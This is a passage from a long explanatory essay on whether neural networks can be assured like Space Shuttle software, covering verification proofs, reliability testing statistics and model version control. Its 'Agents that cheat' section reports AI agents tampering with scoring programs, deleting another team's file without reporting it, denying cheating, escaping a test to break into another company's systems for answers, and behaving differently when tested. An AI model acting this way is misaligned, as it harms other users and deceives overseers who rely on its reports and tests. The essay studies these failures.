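Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network's weights between two graphics processors and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. But they found that once the verifier starts splitting cases, it uses most of its memory for the adjustable slopes of its straight lines, and dividing the weights does not reduce that use.

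General-purpose models are far larger than any network in the competition. Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion of them, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Their inputs are also harder to describe. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, builds text from 50,257 possible fragments, so it has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs just eight fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a proof about all texts up to a given length is infeasible unless the set of texts has some compact description, such as a pattern they all follow.

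*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how far work on language models has got. It tested whether GPT-2's choice of the next token would stay the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input inside the model. The method certified 40 per cent of the samples at a radius of 0.002, which is probably too small to include any other text. The method is also weaker than a strict proof because it relies on a safety multiplier, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after the smaller value let errors through.

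### Errors in the verifiers

A computer-generated proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked wrong, and the winner gave one. A late bug in a single unfinished program caused most of the errors, 955 in all, but a well-established verifier also gave 94 wrong answers. The true number of errors may be higher, since the organisers usually detect a false proof only when a rival verifier finds a counterexample.

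Vibecheck, which came second, was one of the programs with no recorded errors. The entry names two of its developers, but an AI system, Claude Code, wrote the program over two months. NASA would hardly have accepted a verification tool after one competition without recorded errors, whoever wrote it. As a better safeguard, the organisers eventually want each verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check.

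Rounding can also undermine a proof. Most verifiers work with exact numbers, or something close to them, while flight computers round the result of each calculation. The 2025 organisers found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding inside Reluplex meant its proofs were not fully guaranteed. Engineers relying on a proof would therefore need to account for the arithmetic of the computer that will run the network.

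### Stability is not correctness

Most of the picture queries ask about local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer. If *x₀* is the picture and *ε* the largest change allowed to any brightness value, the property is:

*|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i ⇒ f(x) and f(x₀) name the same class*

A network that always gave the same answer would pass, so researchers start from pictures that the network classifies correctly. But then the proof covers only pictures almost identical to those, and it gives no information about any others the camera takes.

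The changes are also very small, far smaller than the change in a picture when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. For the vision transformers, *ε* was one step on a scale of 255 brightness levels. Even on ordinary test pictures, the two networks were right only 60 and 62 per cent of the time. Another set of queries concerned a robot's camera that moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

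Training a network to resist larger changes makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for some of the best networks of this type, which sort small pictures into ten classes. One network, trained to resist changes of two brightness steps, classified 84 per cent of test pictures correctly, and the winning verifier could prove the answer correct and stable for 66 per cent. For the same design trained to resist changes of eight steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

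Some queries come closer to what a user needs. Collins Aerospace submitted networks that predict how much longer a mechanical part will last, with queries that check whether the prediction stays within an expected range for given sensor readings. The winner resolved all 62 of them. The drone controller's queries concern behaviour over time, specifically whether the drone will settle into stable flight. But the controller network has only 275 weights, and the real equations of motion are replaced by a small network that approximates them.

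For networks that use camera images, researchers have found a way to pose queries about locations instead of pixels. They attach an aircraft-taxiing network to a second network that generates the runway scene from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variation. The verifier then has only four inputs to consider and can cover every position in a stretch of taxiway. The winning verifier settled all 60 queries about this pair. The proof applies only to scenes that the second network can generate, so it does not cover a puddle or shadow that the network never learned to generate. The world model in guaranteed safe AI has the same weakness.

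Proofs about language have a similar gap. One set of 1,080 queries concerns whether a chatbot's filter still recognises certain requests, such as a user asking whether the chatbot is human, when they are reworded. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 weights classifies them. The verifiers examined only the small network, and even so, the property being checked failed in 662 queries. Some of those failures may not matter, because each query covers a box around the numbers for the reworded sentences, and parts of the box correspond to no sentence.

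The ACAS Xu properties are more useful than most because they describe what the advice should be in an encounter between aircraft. For a task without a reference like the ACAS Xu table, a faster verifier would mainly produce more proofs of stability.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A verifier normally treats the weights as arbitrary numbers. If researchers knew how a network works, they might use this to skip most of the verification work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a one-layer transformer that receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest. It has about 8,300 weights and 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all for comparison.

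The researchers worked out the network's method by studying its weights. It gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number it attends to most. The researchers then wrote proofs that used this explanation to different degrees. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, so unlike local robustness, it concerns whether answers are correct. The table shows averages over 151 networks they trained from different random starts.

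| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Uses the network's division into separate parts | About 34 million | 95% |
| Uses the full explanation | About 2 million | 70% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is only five percentage points lower. It works because, for this kind of network, getting the right answer on inputs with at most three different numbers guarantees the right answer on related inputs with four. The proof that takes the least computation guarantees a much lower accuracy, because the explanation it relies on is only approximately true.

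This is some evidence against Boiten's view that nothing inside a neural network relates meaningfully to what it does. In this network, people can describe what groups of weights do, and the proofs measure how much of the behaviour those descriptions account for. Engineers therefore have part of the traceability the Shuttle team had, because they can explain why each group of weights is there.

The difficulty is the part that nobody can explain. It looks like noise, and in ordinary use it mostly cancels out. A proof may not assume that, so it has to allow for the worst combination. Suppose each layer adds an unexplained error of up to *d* and can magnify earlier errors by up to *K*. The limit on the error after layer *l* is then:

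*eₗ = K eₗ₋₁ + d*

If *K* is 2, *d* is 0.001 and the first layer receives no error, the limit on the error is about 1 after ten layers and more than 1,000 after twenty. The real error may be tiny throughout, but by then the limit is too large for the proof to establish anything. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors, and suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the errors stay small. They suggest settling for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would provide useful evidence but not proof.

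Later researchers extended the method to networks that do other mathematical tasks. They found that a more detailed explanation gives a better limit for a proof of the same length, but they still had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explains how to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of recognisable features. Its main experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. The method gave a meaningful limit for individual layers of one type, but errors grew too large for it to prove anything about the whole model. The paper concludes that the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

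In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposes deploying conventional programs instead of the network, and using powerful AI to write them along with proofs that they are correct. He reports success rates of 27 to 82 per cent, depending on the programming language, and expects them to rise quickly. Engineers could then replace some learned components with code they can assure in the usual way. This would not help with recognising pedestrians unless a person or an AI system found a conventional program that could do it.

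### What result would change the verdict

Some learned systems can be verified by proof. Verifiers can now prove or disprove all the standard properties of ACAS Xu within hours, and they can prove narrow properties of a network with 138 million weights. The objection that scale rules out proof still holds for general-purpose models, since nobody has proved a useful property of a whole model over the range of inputs that people give it.

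A convincing counterexample would be a proof about a language model with billions of weights that covered every text of a realistic length in some clearly described class. The proven property would have to matter to users, for instance that an agent managing files never issues a delete command unless the user's message contains an explicit instruction to delete. A separate program would need to check the proof, and the proof would have to apply to the arithmetic of the machines that run the model. Developers could enforce that rule more easily with a conventional guard, so the result would matter most if the same method also worked for properties that no guard can check.

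Progress on compact proofs would be an earlier sign. If researchers could keep the proved accuracy close to the measured accuracy as networks grew from one layer to ten, and from thousands of weights to millions, compounding errors would seem solvable with better explanations. If the gap kept widening however well researchers understood the network, engineers would have good reason to stop expecting proofs about large models and rely on statistical evidence instead.

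## Can testing show that failures are rare enough?

When engineers cannot prove that a network is safe, they can run it many times and count the failures. NASA could not do this exhaustively for the Shuttle because it never had enough computer time to simulate everything that could happen in flight.

### What the Shuttle's testers could run

Before the first flight, the engineers who developed and checked the flight software could run either three tests at a time with one flight computer each, or one test with three computers. Orr had to recheck the software that calibrated the navigation instruments on the ground. A run took six hours on the vehicle and 18 in the test laboratory. He got three hours each weekend, so each run took him six or seven weeks. The shortage lasted until 1991, when NASA finished replacing the fleet's computers. After that, the engineers could run six tests at once,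 with up to three computers in each.

The National Research Council reports that IBM, by its own measurements, found about 80 per cent of errors before it assembled a new version and 98 per cent before it first released one. Inspection caught some of these errors. Orr's records show what each layer of testing caught.

| Layer | What it added | An error it caught |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's verification tests | Checks of the finished software against its requirements | In 1985, a check that should have run repeatedly while the boosters burned was in a part of the program that did not repeat |
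| NASA's integration laboratory | The vehicle's other hardware | In 1987, a valve sequence could start when the main engines shut down and leave the steering jets without propellant |
| The crew's training simulator | Astronauts, instructors and the settings for a particular mission | In 1987, guidance failed during a simulated emergency landing across the Atlantic; the mistake was about five years old, but new mission settings exposed it |

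Even with unlimited computer time, the testers would have had to choose what to simulate. One error could stop flight computers after an equipment failure, but only if two operations overlapped within a few milliseconds. Orr gives the chance as 2 per cent in one place and 1 in 18 in another, so even a tester who tried the right scenario would usually have seen nothing wrong.

### How long a clean test must last

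Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is:

*P(no failures) = e^(−λt)*

If the true rate were *p* or higher, this chance would be at most *e^(−pt)*. Testers who want to rule out such a rate therefore run the system until a clean result would be very unlikely at that rate. If they accept a chance *a* of being fooled, they need *e^(−pt) ≤ a*, which gives:

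*t ≥ −ln(a)/p*

For 95 per cent confidence, *a* is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3, so testers need to run the system without failure for about three times the average interval between failures that they want to demonstrate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 per cent confidence means a system that fails more often than the limit allows would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

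The table applies the formula to the limits that aviation commonly uses for large aircraft.

| Effect of a failure | Assurance level | Allowed failures per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 copies running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
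| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Testing alone could therefore support a claim at level D and, if the tests run long enough, at level C. The draft aviation standard for machine learning also stops at level C, though for different stated reasons.

The requirement in the bottom row is so strict because airlines fly a great many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, and each one adds to the risk.

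The same formula works for flights instead of hours. The Shuttle flew 135 times without a software-caused loss, so the record alone shows only that the risk per flight was probably below 3/135, or about 1 in 45. NASA would have needed about 13,200 flights without such a loss to demonstrate the 1 in 4,400 risk that its analysts modelled for 2011. Even the 1 in 45 figure depends on treating the software as one unchanging program, but NASA released many versions.

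Learned components with modest targets are much easier to test. The taxiing network described earlier is allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000, so testers could show that it meets this target by running it on about 15,000 signs without a miss. If it missed one, they would need about 23,700 signs in total. But if the developers retrained the network to correct that miss, they would have a different network and, strictly, would have to restart the count. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, where a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

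### Attempts to get round the limit

The formula depends only on counting failures, so it applies equally to a neural network and to carefully handwritten code. Two papers from 1993 examined whether cleverer methods could do better, and both concluded that such methods could not meet aviation's strictest targets.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli start with reliability growth models, which measure how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and project the trend forward. They applied one to data from six experimental programs, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even if the trends continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

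Faster testing helps with some systems. If a program receives one input a minute and testers can run it 1,000 times faster, the wait for the last bug falls to between 19 and 66 years, though that figure is for a slightly easier target. But flight controls typically take in ten or more inputs a second and already use much of their computer's capacity, so there is less room to speed up their tests.

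A third idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions failed independently, each on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

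Testers also could not establish that very reliable software versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures happen 1,000 times more often than they would if the versions failed independently, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal a joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what a clean test should lead a reasonable person to expect. For someone who starts with no opinion about the software and watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it lasts another *t* hours as:

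*P = t₀/(t₀ + t)*

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give the same odds for the next billion.

They also consider the developer's past success. If ten earlier products built by the same method all proved reliable enough, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will be reliable enough is 11/12. The remaining 1 in 12 chance that it won't be is far too large for an airliner, and even that figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones and somebody knows they all met the target. Combining a good history with a clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not several orders of magnitude more.

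Fixing faults as they appear in service also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### When earlier knowledge can justify more

None of this means that testers must start with no opinion. An engineer who has read the code, traced it to the requirements and found no fault has good reason to expect fewer failures than a stranger would. John Rushby joined the two statisticians in a reply to the problem, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). They suggest that careful development provides evidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If *f* is the probability that this is true, and *q* is the chance per flight that faulty software fails, then:

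*P(no failure in n flights) = f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ*

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If regulators are 99 per cent sure that the software is fault-free, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of running without failure for the life of the fleet, however many flights that is.

A test without failures then supports a much stronger conclusion. Suppose *f* is 0.99 and the aircraft has made 1,000 flights without a software failure. Under the least favourable value of *q*, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 flights is about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 2 for the observer with no opinion.

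Regulators also initially need only enough confidence to cover the first few months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than the whole life of the fleet. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next period. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping, and believe it explains how certification of aircraft software works in practice.

The account is persuasive, but it needs a value for *f*, and in 2014 nobody had measured one. The researchers proposed asking certifiers to consider 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C's objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of the errors those objectives are meant to prevent. Encouragingly, Levy and Perl report that no recorded airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard. This must exclude software that correctly implemented a bad requirement, as in the two Boeing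 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) also reject the idea that their work set a fixed limit for all software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on what people have learned about similar systems. They complain that the industry has wasted two decades when it could have been collecting that knowledge, for example by recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

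### Whether anyone has such knowledge about networks

For most networks, *f* is close to zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that driverless-car software "cannot be expected to be fault-free" because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The taxiing network's requirement allows for some missed signs. When *f* is close to zero, the chance of avoiding failure falls towards zero as the number of flights grows.

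Engineers can still use a weaker belief, such as being 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That belief is consistent with many sets of beliefs about the exact rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to driverless cars, uses the set that gives the lowest final confidence. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), if developers already have fairly high confidence in a car, the amount of failure-free driving they need could fall to a feasible level.

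For a small network that copies an existing calculation, that confidence can come from a proof that the error stays within tolerance for every permitted input, and *f* could then be high. For a network that recognises signs or pedestrians, it would have to come from the service records of similar networks, which are still short. Developers of general-purpose models have even weaker grounds for confidence, because each new model can do things its predecessors could not, so their failures are a poor guide to its own failures.

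### What learning does to a test

Testers of ordinary code can at least find out which parts they have not tested. If no test of the cabin-pressure program includes a normal reading after a low one, the line that resets the counter never runs, and a coverage tool will report it. But code can pass tests with full coverage and still be wrong. In 1983 Shuttle programmers left out statements that should have stopped the software from acting on an invalid crew entry. The software displayed the right error message and then overwrote memory that other parts of the program relied on. The testers had taken every branch in the module both ways, but they missed the damage because they had not recorded data from outside the module.

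Testers of networks get no such help, because a single test case can achieve full coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Testers could instead count how many combinations of on and off units their tests cover, but even a small network has far too many combinations to try them all.

Test data also have to match the conditions of use. In the invented pedestrian results given earlier, the detector did worst on distant pedestrians at night, who made up 5 per cent of the total. Another city might have 40 per cent of its pedestrians close by in daylight, 25 per cent distant in daylight, 10 per cent close by at night and 25 per cent distant at night. The same detector would miss 2.9 per cent of all pedestrians there, instead of 1 per cent.

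The number of tests can also be misleading, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent, and successive pictures are not. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 36,000 in an hour, but they show far fewer separate encounters.

Bridge engineers can test a design with twice the expected load and infer that it will hold lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no equivalent of load, because particular combinations of events cause it to fail. Neural networks have a similar problem. A detector that finds a pedestrian in thick fog may still miss one on a clear day against an unfamiliar background, and a small rewording can change whether a language model refuses a request.

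### Millions of simulated hours

Developers can run a frozen network in simulation on as many computers as they can afford. If 10,000 computers each simulated flight at 100 times real speed, they would complete 3 billion flight hours in 125 days. The simulator also records the position of every simulated aircraft and pedestrian, so nobody has to label the images. The Shuttle's testers had nothing like this capacity, and it is the best reason to hope that testing can achieve more for networks than it did for the Shuttle's software.

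Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Suppose that in one flight hour in a million the aircraft meets a condition the simulator leaves out, and that the network fails in one of every 100 such hours. Those failures alone would occur once every 100 million flight hours, ten times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures, and the simulation would not reveal them however long it ran.

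Two cases from the Shuttle program show how a simulator's inaccuracies can undermine a test. In 1984 engineers believed that the unit that triggered booster separation would tolerate a timing error in the software. A hurried test of the real hardware, shortly before a launch, showed that it would not. A simulator that incorporated the engineers' belief would have passed the software. In the other case, the team tried to reproduce an error that would have mixed ascent and landing software during an emergency return. The simulated Shuttle went out of control before it reached the critical moment, partly because the airflow models were imprecise for that kind of flight.

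When a driverless car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. To find out, engineers have to simulate what the car and everyone near it would have done if the monitor had not braked. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that the answer depends on the simulation's assumptions and may not be definitive.

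Salako and Muhammad also show why the details of each failure matter. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by braking needlessly and two by missing a danger. If the log records only the total, an assessor has to guess how many of the failures were missed dangers. They find that even an assessor who tries to be cautious can end up dangerously optimistic.

The most convincing way to check a simulator is to compare its predictions with what happens on real roads or in real flights, as Waymo does with its crash record. But that works best for events common enough to count, and even Waymo has had very few crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Butler and Finelli warned that a reliability model can be accurate for moderately rare failures and wrong for extremely rare ones, and the same is true of a simulator. Good agreement on minor collisions would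 justify using the simulator to predict somewhat rarer ones, but not to claim a rate of one death in a billion hours.

### Agents that cheat

General-purpose models fail often enough in tests that measuring the rate does not take billions of hours. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

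The 0.8 per cent is not a rate of catastrophic failure, because losing that file would annoy the other team but would not kill anyone. The figure is also an average over repeated runs of 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, not a random sample of what customers ask agents to do. Other tasks can give very different results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute set cyber tasks for five leading models, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Most cheating is harmless, so the true rate of catastrophe could be far lower than 0.8 per cent. But the test cannot set an upper limit on that rate, because it does not cover other causes, such as a person using the model to plan an attack.

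Cheating on small tasks may still be a sign of larger problems, a view Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports this view. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes research Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. It also describes how, in July, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

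Researchers have also found evidence that some models act differently when they recognise a test, so a low failure rate in testing may not carry over to ordinary use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without serious harm. The tasks would have to be drawn at random from its customers' real work, and the agent would have to be unable to tell that it was being tested.

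## Can models be frozen and released as Shuttle software was?

A test result applies only to the version tested. If a developer retrains an agent after three million clean runs, those runs are evidence about a system that customers no longer use. The Shuttle programme kept its test results relevant by controlling which version flew and recording how it differed from the previous one.

### Programs woven from wire

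Apollo's rope memory forced engineers to freeze each program early. A wire that passed through a magnetic core stored a one, and a wire that missed it stored a zero. Workers at Raytheon first threaded the wires by hand. Later they used an adapted textile loom, which followed a punched tape made by the same program that produced the flight software.

Battin recalls in *Some Funny Things Happened on the Way to the Moon* that a rope memory for Apollo took about six weeks to make. Tests took more time, so the software could not be changed within two months of launch. According to BSSw's *Celebrating Apollo's 50th Anniversary*, engineers also needed time before launch to install the rope, test the spacecraft and rehearse with the crew.

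Some engineers wanted a way to make last-minute corrections, while others thought such corrections would be hurried and dangerous. Battin came to favour the freeze, because people who know they cannot make late changes design and test more carefully. The freeze was not quite complete, because the small rewritable memory could hold programs as well as data. After somebody realised this, NASA required strict approval for using it that way.

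### One change on its way to a Shuttle flight

The Shuttle's computers loaded their programs from tape, so NASA needed rules to prevent careless late changes. *Computers in the Space Shuttle Avionics System* reports that early crews carried a programmable calculator to show when the Shuttle would next be in contact with a ground station, because the flight software did not provide this.

The astronaut would have submitted a change request, as anyone on the programme could. In 1981 NASA and IBM were processing about 20 a week. According to the National Research Council, one control board evaluated and ranked each request, and a higher board approved the changes that the first board recommended. NASA's safety and quality office had a vote on the first board, and the flight crew office assessed how each change would affect safety and operations. The programme generally refused requests that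 would push existing software out of memory, so it might well have refused this one.

An approved change went into an operational increment, the programme's name for a numbered release. Each increment took up to 28 months to develop, and the contractors worked on several at once so that one came out about every year. After programmers wrote the change and testers checked it, the build group assembled the approved modules. NASA then took control of the release, and IBM could no longer alter it without the agency's approval.

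Another contractor adapted the release to a particular mission by adding payload data, telemetry formats, mission constants and late corrections, then tested the result. Staff from IBM and Rockwell also built the software independently and compared the copies bit by bit, which would reveal a wrong module or a corrupted file. On average, a new requirement took two years to get from request to use.

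Engineers updated some of the constants on the day of launch. A wrong constant, such as the acceleration limit of 1.61 g, could be as dangerous as wrong code. The four guidance numbers that the primary software passed to the backup in the wrong order were also late updates, meant to allow for the winds on launch day. The National Research Council's 1993 committee did not examine how NASA chose, tested or controlled its constants.

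NASA's records also had to cover the tools. Days before a flight in June 1983, an IBM employee found a bug in the newest version of the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the computer. Programmers had already used that version on more than 200 modules. The team could identify those modules, so it could check each one before the flight.

### The timing fault on STS-41D

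In 1984, a software fault delayed the launch of STS-41D, the first flight of the Shuttle Discovery. To drop the boosters, the primary software sent an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to a unit called the master events controller. The software ran its most urgent tasks 25 times a second. If two particular modules ran in the same cycle, they caused a delay between the commands, and the boosters might not separate. Orr puts the odds of this at 1 in 6.

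Orr attributes the fault to changes that had accumulated since the first flight, not to a single mistake. STS-41D was the first mission at risk. Its crew had already tried to launch with the faulty software on 26 June, but the computers stopped that attempt six seconds before liftoff for an unrelated reason. If the Shuttle had flown and the boosters had failed to separate, the crew would have had four seconds to switch to the backup software. After that, the primary software would have cut the boosters' power, as its requirements specified.

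Engineers found the timing problem on 23 July. IBM's managers told NASA of their concern, and somebody asked for the hardware test described earlier. On 27 August, within hours of the planned launch, the test showed that the controller would not tolerate the error. Programmers wrote a patch, and teams around the country tested it. The head of the Shuttle project office then held the launch longer so that people could look for anything they had missed. In all, the fault delayed the launch by two days.

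Orr's view that the management process worked perfectly is right only for the period after people had doubts, when they could get a test, stop a launch and release a small correction quickly. By then the programme had approved every change that contributed to the fault, and a crew had already sat on the launch pad with the fault present. Release control recorded each change, but people still had to work out how the changes would interact.

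### Copying a model exactly

A developer can freeze a model's weights more easily than NASA could freeze a program. The weights are a file that anyone with access can copy perfectly and store for years. A cryptographic hash function calculates a short fingerprint from the file, usually 256 bits long. If even one weight differs, the fingerprint almost certainly differs, so an engineer can confirm in minutes that a server holds the weights the testers used.

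The fingerprint does not show how the weights were produced. IBM and Rockwell could rebuild the Shuttle's software from approved source code and get the same bits, so by comparing the two copies they also checked that nothing unapproved had gone in. A second team that retrained a large model from the same data would almost certainly get different weights, because training uses random numbers and runs on thousands of processors whose timing varies. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on records of the training run. For a small network, a developer can fix the random numbers and the order of the calculations so that a second team could repeat the training exactly.

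A chatbot's answers depend not only on the weights but also on the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), any filters and tools, the settings for choosing words, and the software that runs the model. A version number that covers only the weights would be incomplete, like a Shuttle release number that left out the mission constants.

### The same weights, different answers

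One cause of variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score, *sᵢ*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*P(i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)*

The software then picks a fragment at random using these probabilities. *T*, called the temperature, controls how much chance affects the choice. If only two fragments are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time when *T* is 1, and 88 per cent when *T* is 0.5. At a temperature of zero it always picks the fragment with the highest score.

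Even then, the answer can vary, because computers round the result of each calculation and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a network adds up so many products that small differences are common.

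On a busy server, the order of additions can depend on other people's requests, because the software processes several requests at once and divides up the sums differently depending on how many there are. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Two continuations were then nearly tied, and most runs took one while a few took the other, so the text diverged from there.

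When the researchers rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version of their software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Developers can therefore get repeatable answers if they accept slower or more expensive service.

Aviation engineers face the same rounding problem when they move a network from the training computers to an aircraft. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a limit on how far the two versions may differ. If *y* is the true answer, *f₁(x)* the trained network's answer and *f₂(x)* the installed network's, then:

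*|y − f₂(x)| ≤ |y − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|*

The installed network's error is at most the trained network's error plus the difference between the two networks' outputs. Rounding can therefore change the output by as much as the requirement allows beyond the trained network's own error. Valot and colleagues applied this to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error on 4,288 test samples was 0.55 against an allowed 1.0, which left room for a difference of about 0.44. A stricter requirement, on how well the estimates follow changes in the true weight, reduced the allowed difference to 0.008. Valot and colleagues then tried several ways of storing the network's numbers.

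| Number format | Largest difference from the trained network | Within the 0.008 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on a processor for embedded systems | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |

Checking that outputs differ only slightly on a sample of inputs is a practical alternative to requiring identical bits, which Valot and colleagues consider costly. However, an input outside the sample could produce a larger difference. The method also depends on the output being a number, so that a small rounding difference usually causes only a small error. In a chatbot, a tiny difference in scores can change which word is chosen, and the model then continues from different text. Testers would have to judge whether the two answers were equally good,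 perhaps by comparing how many of a large set of tests each version passed.

Errors in the serving software can do much more damage than rounding. In September 2025 Anthropic described three faults that had made its Claude models' answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and at the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another put Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions. The third was a latent compiler fault that could make the software leave out the most probable text fragments when choosing which to produce next.

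None of the three faults was in the weights, so a fingerprint of the weights would have matched throughout. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also runs Claude on several types of hardware, and the faults affected them differently, which made the complaints look inconsistent. IBM's 1983 compiler bug was similar, but IBM had a list of the affected modules and a deadline for checking them.

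### What retraining changes

When the Shuttle team changed 2 per cent of the program, reviewers could read the changed lines and focus their tests on the parts those lines affected. Retraining a model, by contrast, may change nearly every weight. Developers can list the differences between the old and new weights, but reviewers could not predict from that list how the model will behave.

A network with only two weights is enough to show why a correction spreads. Suppose its answer is:

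*f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*

The weights *w₁* and *w₂* are 2 and 3. For the input (1, 1) the answer is 5, and the engineers want 6. They train on this one example, using the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.25. The gradient is −2 for each weight, so training adds 0.5 to each, and the weights become 2.5 and 3.5. The answer is now 6, but the answer for the input (1, 0) has also changed, from 2 to 2.5, because both inputs use *w₁*. The engineers didn't want that answer to change. In a large network, very different inputs share many weights.

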